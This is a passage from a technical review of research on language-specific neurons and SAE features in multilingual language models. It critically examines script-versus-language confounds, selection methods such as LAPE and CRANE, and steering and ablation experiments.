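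Such a shift can still raise accuracy greatly. Suppose a model scores the first of two options 2.5 higher than the second when the first is correct, and 0.5 higher when it is not. The model always picks the first option, which is correct for half of the questions. Subtracting 1.5 from the difference makes every answer correct. The scores already distinguished the two cases, and steering removed a bias towards one label. Comparing steering with a constant added directly to the label scores, tuned on the same validation questions, would show whether the language features contribute anything beyond removing this bias.

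The vector also contains more than language. Wang and Koehn compute it by decoding the negative of the feature differences and then reversing the sign. If the decoder has the usual constant term, this leaves a negative copy of that term in the vector, identical for every language. Steering at layer 6 gave a slightly larger gain on the XCOPA validation questions than steering at the last layer, 13.9 points against 13.4. Because 41 layers follow layer 6, the vector could affect how the model processes the question there, but the main results all come from the last layer.

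## What the selected units respond to: script, word order and linguistic structure

ParsBERT is a language model trained only on Persian text. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to it using text in several other languages. LAPE selected many "Japanese" neurons, a moderate number for Hindi and Russian, and very few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. A model trained only on Persian can hardly have learned Japanese, so these neurons must respond to something simpler. The paper's explanation is that they respond to the unfamiliar script.

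Multilingual models have learned the languages in question, so their units could represent either the language or its written form. In April 2026, Verma and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the script or word order of the same sentences and checking whether the selection still found the same units. They studied Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with most of the detail on Llama-3.2-1B. They used LAPE to select feed-forward neurons. To select SAE features, they used Andrylie and colleagues' version of LAPE, but with a looser rule for what counts as language-specific. For example, a feature active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 45% of Marathi tokens counts as shared under the original rule but as Hindi-specific under theirs.

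### The same sentences in two scripts

The main test used 997 sentences from the FLORES+ dataset in 11 languages: Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Urdu, Russian, Bulgarian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, English and Spanish. A rule-based program rewrote the sentences in Latin letters, once with accents and other marks and once in plain letters. Verma's group then selected units for each version and compared the lists by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

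$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 100 units share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25, which is lower than the 40% of each list that is shared.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between native-script and romanised lists was usually below 0.3 and averaged about 0.11. It rose to about 0.3 for neurons around layer 9 and stayed low in every layer for SAE features. The overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, the average overlap between scripts was about 0.25.

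Verma and colleagues call the lists nearly disjoint. That is reasonable for the small model, where an overlap of 0.11 means that lists of equal length share 20% of their units. It is too strong for Llama-3-8B, where an overlap of 0.25 means that they share 40%. Two random lists that each contained 1% of a model's units would have an overlap of only 0.005.

The two romanised versions also shared few units with each other, although both use the Latin alphabet and differ only in diacritics, such as the one on "ś". Script alone cannot explain this. The units seem to depend on the exact spelling, or on the tokens it produces, so "surface form" describes the result better than "script".

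### How the selection affects the overlap

According to the appendix, the group ran the whole LAPE procedure three times, once for each version of the text, so native and romanised Hindi were never two of the languages in the same run. If they had been, the score would have been biased against units that ignore script, because a unit equally active on both would have had an entropy of at least 0.69, compared with zero for a unit active on only one.

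Separate runs have their own problem, because LAPE scores a unit relative to the other languages in the run, and romanisation changed those too. This affected even English, whose text romanisation leaves unchanged. A later experiment in the paper uses a set of English neurons that the selection found only in the native-script run. These neurons probably respond to Latin letters. In the native-script run, only English and Spanish activate them, so their entropy is low. Once every language is in Latin letters, every language activates them, and their entropy is too high for selection.

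Because the list has a fixed length, the overlap between runs can also understate how many units respond to a language regardless of script. Suppose the list has 1,000 places, and the model has 900 neurons for scripts and 500 for languages regardless of script. If the script neurons have lower entropy, the native-script list will contain all 900 of them and only 100 language neurons. In the romanised run, the script neurons no longer distinguish the languages, so the list contains all 500 language neurons and 500 others. The two lists share 100 of 1,900 neurons, an overlap of 0.05, even though half the neurons in the romanised list respond to language regardless of script. A more direct test would keep the native-script list fixed and measure how active its units are on romanised text.

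This cannot explain the whole result, because the SAE version of LAPE has no fixed length and its overlap was also low. However, those SAEs may lack good features for romanised text, which was probably rare in their training data.

The near-zero overlap with English is weaker evidence for Verma and colleagues' conclusion that romanised text does not make the model treat a language like English. LAPE finds so few English neurons that the overlap could hardly be high. In Gurgurov and colleagues' counts for Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap would be only 0.08 even if all 61 English neurons were among the 781 Hindi ones. English was probably also in the same run as the romanised languages, which would have made LAPE less likely to select any unit they shared.

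### Tokens and competence

A change of script changes every token, and therefore every input vector the model receives. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenisation is not the whole explanation because the overlap stays low in the middle layers, far from the input. But the residual stream carries information about the tokens through all layers, and a neuron in layer 10 can still respond to it. The low overlap in later layers therefore shows that the difference persists, but doesn't identify its cause.

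Another possibility is that the models simply do not understand the romanised text. To check, the group had them translate both versions into English after eight examples, and scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference translation. Some of the results, with native script first and romanised text second:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
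|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 / 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 / 0.14 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.76 / 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.33 |
| Japanese | 0.54 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.14 | 0.71 / 0.19 |

The larger models understand romanised Russian well, yet Verma and colleagues report that the units for Russian still differ between scripts. This is their best evidence that the separation is not due only to a lack of understanding. They also cite Spanish, but it is already written in Latin letters. No model in the study did well on romanised Japanese, and Llama-3.2-1B, the source of most of the detailed results, barely understood romanised Hindi.

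A comparison of the two Llama models also suggests that the overlap between scripts depends partly on how well a model understands romanised text. The larger model translates romanised text better, and its overlap is more than twice as high. Verma and colleagues describe the separation between scripts as a lasting trait of the architecture, but these results are equally consistent with a separation that shrinks as models learn more romanised text.

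The text was romanised by a rule-based program that converts each letter by a fixed scheme, whereas people who write Hindi in Latin letters use informal spellings. Models have probably seen much more of the informal spellings. The group also looked at a dataset of more natural romanisations for South Asian languages, but only as a supplement because its sentences do not match across languages.

### Shuffled words

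Verma and colleagues next shuffled the words of each sentence and selected the units again, using up to 1,000 examples per language from each of three datasets (FLORES+, XNLI and PAWS-X). This time most units stayed the same. The overlap averaged about 0.6, which means that two lists of equal length would share about 75% of their units. It was often above 0.7 for Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the languages written in Cyrillic. In Llama-3.2-1B, SAE features for several Latin-script languages were less stable than the neurons.

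Some of these high values may be trivial. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words, and the description of the procedure omits how sentences in these languages were split. Splitting at spaces would have left many of them nearly unchanged. Korean and Russian use spaces and were also stable, so the main finding does not depend on how the other three languages were split.

The selected units evidently depend little on word order. They may still respond to grammar, because shuffling leaves each word intact, and a neuron that responds to Russian case endings or Hindi postpositions would still find them in the shuffled text. A neuron that represents Russian in the abstract would also respond, since shuffled Russian is still recognisably Russian. The test therefore cannot show whether the units respond to script or to language.

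Both overlap tests would be easier to interpret with a baseline for chance variation, such as the overlap between lists from two samples of ordinary Hindi. If that overlap were 0.8, shuffling would account for only about half of the change.

### Typology in the shared units

The selected units might still reflect deeper properties of languages. Verma and colleagues tested this with lang2vec, a database that describes languages by family, syntax, sound system and other properties. They used each unit's average activation on text in a language to predict each of that language's properties from that number alone. They tested the predictions on languages they had left out of the fitting and scored them by $R^2$, the share of the variation between languages that the prediction explains. For each unit, they kept the best score within each group of properties.

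In both Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, units selected in both scripts scored higher than units selected only for native or only for romanised text. If these shared units follow family membership regardless of script, they are the study's best candidates for representing something more abstract than spelling.

The scores are uncertain. If the probes used the 11 languages of the romanisation test, each of the five rounds held out only two or three languages, which is very few for estimating $R^2$. Keeping the best-scoring of many properties also raises the scores by chance. The difference between groups of units could also arise simply because units that pass the selection twice have stronger and more consistent preferences. The shuffling test counts against this explanation, however, because neurons selected both before and after shuffling predicted typology no better than the others.

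In Llama-3.2-1B, a language's family could be predicted from early layers, and properties of its sound system mainly from the deepest ones. A text model has no access to sound, but related languages often have similar sound systems. A unit that responds to Slavic languages could therefore be used to predict their consonants even if it doesn't represent consonants.

### Interventions on the selected units

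To find out which units matter during processing, the group changed them in all layers at once and measured perplexity on 100 sentences per language. They divided the units from the romanisation test into those selected in both scripts and those selected only in native script. For Hindi text, they replaced the units' activations with averages from English, and vice versa. The table gives perplexity relative to the unmodified model, with the result for equally many random neurons in brackets for the Llama models:

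| Text | Units replaced | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Both scripts | 1.05 (0.98) | 1.06 (0.99) | 2.23 |
| Hindi | Native script only | 0.31 (0.97) | 7.74 (0.95) | 0.68 |
| English | Both scripts | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.95 (0.99) | 0.90 |
| English | Native script only | 1.50 (0.96) | 0.82 (1.00) | 5.21 |

In the Llama models, the script-bound units have much larger effects than the shared ones. But for Hindi in Gemma-2-2B, replacing the shared units more than doubled perplexity, while replacing the script-bound units lowered it. Replacing random neurons multiplied perplexity by 1.04.

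The model's generated texts show that it had switched from Hindi to English, so its perplexity ratio of 0.31 is not evidence of better Hindi. Verma and colleagues attribute the low ratio to the higher probability of English text. That explanation holds only if they measured perplexity on the model's own output, because a push towards English should raise perplexity on a fixed Hindi text, as it did in Llama-3-8B.

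For the units from the shuffling test, they used zeroing instead of replacement. These are the results for units selected both before and after shuffling, again with random neurons in brackets:

| Text | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Chinese | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |
| French | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
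| English | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |

The effect is large for Hindi in both Llama models and smaller but consistent for Chinese. Zeroing units selected only before shuffling had little effect in the small Llama model, with a ratio of 1.08 for Hindi.

The controls for Gemma-2-2B are too unstable to support a conclusion. Zeroing one random set of neurons cut Chinese perplexity to 15% of its original value, and zeroing another tripled it. The significance tests compare 100 sentences, so they do not measure how much the result depends on the choice of random neurons. Testing many random sets per condition would solve this.

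The starting perplexities are also implausibly high. For English in Llama-3.2-1B, replacing the script-bound units multiplied perplexity by 1.50 and raised it by about 1,177 points, so it must have started at around 2,400. Other rows of the published results imply nearly the same value, but one would expect a value in the tens for ordinary English sentences. The cause is unclear. Until someone repeats the measurements, only the largest effects and the changes visible in the generated text deserve much weight.

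### Do the script-independent units matter most?

The paper's main text concludes that generation depends most on units that are stable under changes of script or word order, but the results support this only for word order. In the script test, the stable units had mild effects in the Llama models. The appendix concludes from these effects that units not tied to script are not causally important and that script-related units are the most important, which contradicts the main text.

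The mild effects do not show that either. If a unit behaves similarly in Hindi and English, replacing its Hindi average with its English average barely changes it, however important it is to the model's output. Zeroing the shared units would be a better test and would allow direct comparison with the shuffling results.

Set size may also explain part of the pattern. If the lists are of equal length, an overlap of 0.11 makes the script-bound set four times as large as the shared set, and an overlap of 0.6 after shuffling makes the stable set three times as large as the rest. In both experiments, the set with the larger effect in Llama-3.2-1B would then also be the larger set. The random controls match each set in size, but they do not make the two sets comparable with each other.

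Zeroing the order-independent Hindi units in Llama-3.2-1B made the model mix scripts within words. For example, it wrote the Hindi word for "tenants" as "किरायedarों", which starts and ends in Devanagari but has the right sounds in Latin letters in the middle. Zeroing random neurons did not have this effect. The model had chosen the right Hindi word but could not keep to one script, much like the model that slipped from Simplified into Traditional Chinese in Tang and colleagues' test. In other examples, Llama switched to English altogether, so the same units affect more than script.

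### Switching the script alone

If a model represents script and language separately, it should be possible to change one and keep the other. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, did this with Hindi and Arabic, using the Latin spellings people commonly write. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation on native-script sentences from the average on the same sentences in Latin letters. Both sets have the same language and content, so the difference should mainly reflect script.

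Adding this vector in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B switched the output script in most cases, and subtracting it did the reverse. When asked in Devanagari how to improve time management, the steered model answered in romanised Hindi. The vector also pushed output into Latin letters for languages not used to build it, in scripts such as Cyrillic, Greek and Thai. The opposite vector was less precise. It sometimes moved Polish towards Cyrillic, but also French towards Arabic script and Indonesian towards Thai script.

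A few attention heads seem to control much of this choice. The group gave the model romanised Hindi prompts and replaced the output of five heads, all in layer 20 or later, with their output on the same prompts in Devanagari. When it did this at every token, all 70 answers were in Devanagari. Replacing five random heads had no such effect, and neither did replacing only the top two or three. Heads selected on Arabic could also switch Russian between Cyrillic and Latin. Verma and colleagues did not examine attention heads, so their lists would miss this mechanism.

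These answers stayed in Hindi or Russian while the script changed, so the model must have kept the choice of language in a form that does not depend on the output script. It could have taken the language from the words of the prompt, which the intervention did not change. The experiment therefore separates language from script during generation, but it does not locate a unit for Hindi itself.

The same study used the logit lens and found that models often pass through Latin spellings when they convert a word from one non-Latin script to another. As Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appeared in layers 20 to 40 before the Devanagari letters. Zeroing the order-independent units may have exposed a similar intermediate spelling, which would explain the Latin letters in the middle of the damaged Hindi word, but nobody has tested this.

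Different scripts for the same language also became easier to tell apart in later layers. Most LAPE neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are also in those layers, so the method may select heavily from the part of the model that prepares the written form of the output.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian is a cleaner test case than romanised Hindi, because people regularly write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters and can convert one into the other almost exactly. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared the SAE features active on 30 Serbian sentences, their paraphrases and unrelated sentences in five Gemma 3 models. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap for three of them:

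| Comparison | 270M | 4B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, two scripts | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase, both in Latin script | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Unrelated sentences, both in Latin script | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin Serbian and English | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

In the larger models, changing a sentence's script altered the active features less than rephrasing it did. In the smallest model, changing the script altered them more, so the paper's general claim that script has the smaller effect holds only for the larger models. The two script versions of a sentence have very different tokens, so different tokenisation does not necessarily lead to different active features.

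This result is compatible with the romanisation test because Karne counted all active features, while Verma's group counted only those that distinguish languages. Features that represent a sentence's meaning can be the same in both scripts even if the language-associated ones differ.

The comparisons between unrelated sentences are harder to explain by script. In the largest model, two unrelated Serbian sentences shared as many features across scripts as within one script (0.21 in both cases). Serbian and English sentences shared fewer, with little difference between Serbian in Latin letters (0.164) and in Cyrillic (0.159). Some features therefore seem to respond to Serbian in either alphabet, though they could be responding to something less specific, such as any language rarer than English in the training data.

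The evidence is limited to final-token activations on 30 machine-translated sentence sets, and Karne did not change any features to see their effect. The obvious next step would be to run LAPE on Serbian in both alphabets, with Russian and English for comparison. Units active on Serbian in both alphabets but not on Russian or English would be good candidates for language units. Units active on Cyrillic Serbian and Russian but not on Latin Serbian would be script units.

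### Grammar shared across languages

Grammar gives the clearest evidence of structure that does not depend on script. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for features that represent number, gender, tense and similar concepts in 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, which Verma and colleagues also used, and Aya-23-8B, which is more multilingual.

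Researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream in the middle of each model. For each concept and language, they trained a simple classifier, such as one that detects whether a French sentence contains a plural. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's decision and kept the 32 most influential. The sets for the same concept in different languages had a Jaccard overlap of up to 0.5. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it, including French and Hebrew, which use different scripts.

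Removing all features that were influential in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average accuracy in Llama-3-8B to 61%. Removing only the quarter of these that were influential in the most languages reduced it almost as much, to 64%. A small number of widely shared features therefore carries most of the grammatical information that the classifiers use.

A classifier can rely on information that the model does not use, so Brinkmann and colleagues also changed single features while Llama-3-8B translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to alter the tense, number or gender of the translation, usually without affecting the other concepts. Some attempts failed or produced nonsense, and they had to tune the activations separately for each concept and language. Some features that strongly affected a classifier also had little effect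 on generated text. The test covered only languages written in Latin script, so the evidence across scripts comes from the classifiers.

The SAEs may have made the features look more widely shared than they are. Their training text was mostly English, so they may have learned few features for the grammar of other languages and represented it with English features instead. The group checked that the SAEs could reconstruct activations in other languages, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out.

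Shared grammar features and script-bound units are compatible findings because the two studies selected their units in opposite ways. A feature that is active on plurals in every language has an entropy close to the maximum, so LAPE discards it. Brinkmann's group selected features for their role in grammar, whatever the language. To write a plural verb in Hindi, a model needs to represent that the subject is plural, which it can do the same way for every language, and to produce the right Devanagari tokens. Verma and colleagues accept that shared components exist alongside the script-bound ones. Their title, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, makes a broader claim, but their neuron lists cover at most 1% of a model and include only neurons chosen for responding differently to different languages.

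## What a successful intervention shows about what the model encodes

Raising the activations of neurons that are active mostly on German text often makes the model answer in German. This doesn't show that the neurons encode German, because neurons that respond to something narrower than a language could also be active mostly on German text and have the same effect when their activations are raised.

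A unit that makes a model write in Hindi might respond to the Devanagari script rather than to the language. It would be active mostly on Hindi text, and raising its activation would make Devanagari letters more likely. If most of the Devanagari text in the training data is Hindi, the model would then usually continue in Hindi. Hindi is a clearer example than German, which shares its alphabet with many of the other languages in these studies.

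Another unit might respond to common Hindi words. Raising its activation would make the residual stream look as if such words had just appeared, and the text after them is nearly always Hindi. LAPE would not select a neuron that responds to a single word, because it would not be active often enough, but it could select one that responds to many common words and endings.

A unit might also just raise the scores of Hindi tokens. It would be active on Hindi text because the next token there is nearly always Hindi. Some researchers would say that such a unit encodes Hindi, so part of the disagreement is about what "encode" means. The stronger claim is that a unit's activity follows the language even when the script and the choice of words vary, and that the rest of the model uses this activity as an indicator of the language.

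### Romanised Hindi, Serbian and Urdu

These explanations make different predictions for text in which language and script do not go together:

| What the unit responds to | Hindi in Latin letters | Serbian in two alphabets | Hindi and Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script | A Devanagari unit is inactive | A Cyrillic unit is active on Cyrillic Serbian and on Russian | A Devanagari unit is active on Hindi only |
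| Common words as spelled | Inactive | Active in one alphabet, mostly inactive on Russian | Active on one of the two |
| The likely next token | Inactive, unless the next token is in Devanagari | Active when the next token is in one of the alphabets | Active on one of the two |
| The language | Active | Active in both alphabets, inactive on Russian | Depends on whether they count as one language |

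Verma and colleagues' romanisation test counts against the last row for most LAPE units, since most units selected for one script were not selected for the other. The test cannot distinguish between the other three rows, because romanisation changes the letters, the spelling of every word and the next token together. Even a true Hindi unit would stay inactive if the model did not recognise the romanised text as Hindi.

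Serbian avoids that last problem because both of its alphabets are in ordinary use. Adding Russian helps distinguish a unit for Cyrillic from a unit for Serbian words. Karne's comparison suggests that some features activate on Serbian text in either alphabet, but it involved no interventions.

Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary, but differ in script and much of their formal vocabulary. A unit for the common spoken language would be active on both. A unit for Hindi as distinct from Urdu would have to respond to the formal words or to the script, so "this unit encodes Hindi" could mean either. Verma and colleagues include Hindi, Urdu and Marathi among their languages, and Marathi shares Hindi's Devanagari script. If the Hindi units overlap more with the Marathi ones than with the Urdu ones, script is the likelier explanation, though Marathi is also related to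 Hindi. Romanising the Urdu text does not make it match the Hindi, because Urdu spelling usually omits short vowels and a letter-by-letter conversion gives different words.

None of these texts distinguishes a unit that recognises Hindi from one that promotes Hindi tokens, because in running text the next word is in the same language as the previous words. An English prompt that asks for an answer in Hindi would distinguish them. Just before the answer begins, the unit that promotes Hindi tokens should be active and the unit that recognises Hindi should not.

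### Four properties that can come apart

The word "encode" covers at least four properties, each with its own test:

| Property | What it means | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | The units are more active on one language than on others | LAPE or average precision |
| Decodability | A classifier can identify the language from the activations | A probe |
| Sufficiency for control | Changing the units makes the model write in the language | Steering |
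| Necessity | The model gets worse at the language without the units | Zeroing or replacement |

Being able to decode a language from a model's activations does not guarantee being able to control the model's output language. In *CLaS-Bench*, linear probes identified languages with over 99% accuracy, but steering with their weights gave a language steering score of 48.6, far below DiffMean's.

Selectivity does not guarantee control either. Of the 21 languages in Gurgurov and colleagues' study, Tibetan has the most selected neurons in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, yet steering the instruction-tuned version towards Tibetan with LAPE neurons scored 7.6. The two versions may differ, and the model writes poor Tibetan even when prompted to. The neurons may well respond to Tibetan input even though the model has little ability to write the language.

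A selective unit may also be unnecessary. Replacing the values of Llama's English LAPE neurons with their averages on other languages hardly affected its predictions on English text. A unit can also be necessary without being selective, since LAPE discards neurons that every language needs.

It is hard to test whether particular units are necessary for producing a language. If removing them has no effect, the model may normally use them but have other units that can take over. An effect may come from general damage to the model, so the test also has to show that the removal affects other languages less.

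### CRANE: selecting neurons by relevance

*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) defines language-specific neurons by necessity. A set of neurons is specific to Vietnamese, for example, if removing it harms the model's performance in Vietnamese more than in other languages. Le and Li chose candidate neurons in LLaMA-2 7B by their contribution to the output rather than their activity.

To estimate that contribution, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the model's output score and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that produced it, keeping the total constant. If a score of 10 comes from two neurons that contributed 7 and 3, those neurons receive 7 and 3, which the procedure then divides among the units in the previous layer. Every neuron gets one relevance value per text.

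For each neuron and language, Le and Li then compute the kurtosis of these values,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when most values lie close together and a few lie far away. After normalising it within each layer, they select neurons with high kurtosis in the target language.

Kurtosis is an odd measure of importance. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on half of the Vietnamese texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. If its relevance is 1 on only one text in a hundred, its kurtosis is 98. Dividing every relevance value by a thousand leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so a neuron that hardly affects the output can score as high as one that affects it greatly. The selection therefore favours neurons that matter far more on a few texts than on the rest, whatever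 their overall importance. Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates, then test whether those neurons are necessary by setting their outputs to zero.

They summarise the result in a score called LangSpec-F1. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the loss in the target language, $\Delta_{\max}$ the largest loss in any other language and $S_\ell$ the original score, then

$$P = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\Delta_\ell + \Delta_{\max}}, \qquad R = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{S_\ell}, \qquad \text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

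Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, a loss of 14.9 points, while the largest other loss was 10.6 points, in English. This gives $P = 0.58$, $R = 0.40$ and a score of 0.47. The random sets in the table match the size of the corresponding language's set:

| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | |
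| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

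The Vietnamese neurons pass the test, but the Chinese neurons fail it. Zeroing the Chinese neurons hurt Vietnamese and English more than Chinese. It also scored lower than zeroing random neurons, which contradicts the paper's statement that CRANE beats both baselines in every setting.

The English result is also weaker than its score suggests. All three tests are multiple-choice with four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Zeroing the English neurons removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in English, but three quarters in Vietnamese and more than two thirds in Chinese. These neurons look more like ones the model needs for all three languages than ones specific to English. That would fit the logit-lens finding that the middle layers of LLaMA-2 hold concepts in a form close to English words.

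English is also tested with MMLU, Chinese with C-Eval and Vietnamese with Belebele. Belebele tests comprehension of a given passage, while MMLU and C-Eval mostly test knowledge. A neuron that helps with reading passages in any language would therefore look specific to Vietnamese. Belebele exists in 122 language versions, so it would be easy to use it for all three languages.

Zeroing LAPE neurons did less damage than zeroing random ones. This may be partly because LAPE neurons matter mostly for writing in the language, which choosing among four options doesn't require. Le and Li also asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 10, but LAPE neurons again had little effect. Zeroing the Chinese LAPE neurons even raised the Chinese rating from 2.37 to 2.67. This is hard to reconcile with Tang and colleagues' result for the 70-billion-parameter model, in which the Chinese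 rating fell sharply. The smaller model's rating had less room to fall because it started low, but that doesn't explain why it rose.

The open-ended results for CRANE's neurons are mixed. The Chinese score fell from 2.37 to 1.47 when the Chinese neurons were zeroed, more than the scores for the other two languages did. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the English score by 1.10 points and the Vietnamese score by 0.21, but the Vietnamese score started at 1.93 and could not fall below 1.

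The clearest case is the chat version of the model, in which Le and Li zeroed the same neurons without selecting them again. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese rating from 7.01 to 4.94 and left English almost unchanged (7.99 to 7.91), but it also lowered Chinese from 6.83 to 5.51. Zeroing the English neurons lowered Vietnamese by 3.77 points and English by 2.04.

Across both versions of the model and both kinds of test, turning off a language's CRANE neurons lowered that language's score more than any other language's in six of 12 cases, compared with four expected by chance. Testing necessity directly is the right approach, and CRANE finds neurons with larger effects than LAPE does in these tests. But only the Vietnamese neurons consistently affect their own language most.

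### Reading a language and writing it

A model that translates French into English has to recognise French and write English. In *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026) tried to find separate neurons for the two tasks. They studied SeamlessM4T v2 and Qwen2-Audio, which accept both speech and text, and used Kojima and colleagues' average-precision method to select neurons at several points during generation.

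They selected "language-representation" neurons for distinguishing German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese input while the model translated it into English. Since the output is always English, these neurons cannot simply promote tokens of the input language. They selected "language-control" neurons during speech recognition, where the model transcribes audio.

The first definition is cleaner. In speech recognition, the input and output are in the same language, so a "control" neuron may respond to the language of either. Translating from one fixed language into several others would isolate the output language.

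Comparing speech and text helps test the script explanation, because speech has no script. A neuron that distinguishes French from the other languages in both speech and text, while the output stays English, is unlikely to respond only to written characters. In Qwen2-Audio, 45–47% of the selected representation neurons were the same for speech and text, compared with 14–16% for random neurons from the same parts of the model, and the shared neurons belonged to the same language in both. This is good evidence that the neurons encode something more abstract than script, although a French neuron could still be responding to French words, spoken or written.

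In SeamlessM4T, only 5–7% of the language neurons were the same for speech and text, fewer than the 14–15% for random neurons. At the first generation step, the shared neurons mostly belonged to the same language. At later steps, more of the overlap was between related languages. The two models therefore differ in whether speech and text use the same language neurons.

Nakai and colleagues overwrote 2,000 of SeamlessM4T's control neurons with their median values while the model repeated a text. They had selected the neurons in speech recognition, but overwriting them also changed the output in this task. The effect was 0.36 times as large as in speech recognition for neurons selected at the sixth generation step, and 0.49 times as large for those selected at the eleventh. But they measured the effect as the share of tokens in the target script, either Latin or East Asian, so a neuron that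 controls only the script would score the same as one that controls the language, and a switch from German to French would not count.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "hot", in nine languages (54 prompts) and traced which neurons contributed to its answers. An earlier study of a Claude model had found separate features for the language, the concept and the property that links a word to its opposite, such as temperature. Arora's group found neurons of all three kinds in Llama.

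Hundreds of neurons strongly indicated the language. They were spread over the whole depth of the model, with a large peak in the final layers, while concept neurons were in the early and middle layers. The researchers found no single neuron that controls the output language, although a single neuron can affect other aspects of this model's output. In another test, changing the activation of one neuron made the model answer with a state instead of its capital on most questions.

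The automatic descriptions of these neurons fit the common-word explanation fairly well. One of the top German neurons responds to conjunctions such as "und", another to "um" or "ich", and one of the top French neurons to French connecting words. Arora's group suggests that the neurons may handle different parts of writing a language, such as producing words of a certain type. Automatic descriptions are often unreliable, though, and the description of one strong German neuron mentions Dutch articles and conjunctions. The prompts also make neurons that respond to particular words more likely to be selected, since the six prompts in each language presumably differ in only one word. A neuron that responds to the French word for "opposite" would separate the French prompts perfectly from all the others.

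Chou and colleagues' success with a single SAE feature is compatible with the absence of a controlling neuron, because a feature's direction in the residual stream can combine small contributions from hundreds of neurons. A feature that seems to act as a single switch may therefore combine many narrow neurons, none of which represents the language as a whole.

### Different units with the same effect

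Researchers often check a claim about where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that this check is incomplete. A successful edit does not show that the component was necessary for the change or the best place to make it.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes the point with an experiment on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The experiment used 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. An existing method selects the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds to each head's output the average difference between its outputs for true and false answers. This edit worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random ones, which seemed to confirm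 that the selected heads were special.

When the added vectors were trained to make true answers more likely, instead of being computed from averages, intervening on the selected heads worked about as well as training that could change every attention layer. But random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five also matched the full training, and none of the five distinguished true answers from false ones especially well.

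The average-based test was misleading because it used the same statistics to select the heads and to change them. Language studies usually do the same. When researchers set randomly chosen neurons to their Japanese averages, little changes, because a typical neuron has a similar average in every language. Random neurons are therefore almost certain to fail this test, so their failure does not show that they could not control the language. A fairer test would train the values added to about 600 random neurons to make the model answer in Japanese as often as possible, then do the same for the 638 neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues selected.

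There are reasons to be cautious about extending this result to language. Training puts new information into the added vector, so its success may reflect the training more than the head. The edits were also less local than they sound, because in the published formula the strength of each edit depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in a layer. Only the added vector is limited to the chosen heads. Finally, Wang and Veitch tested only one model and one behaviour.

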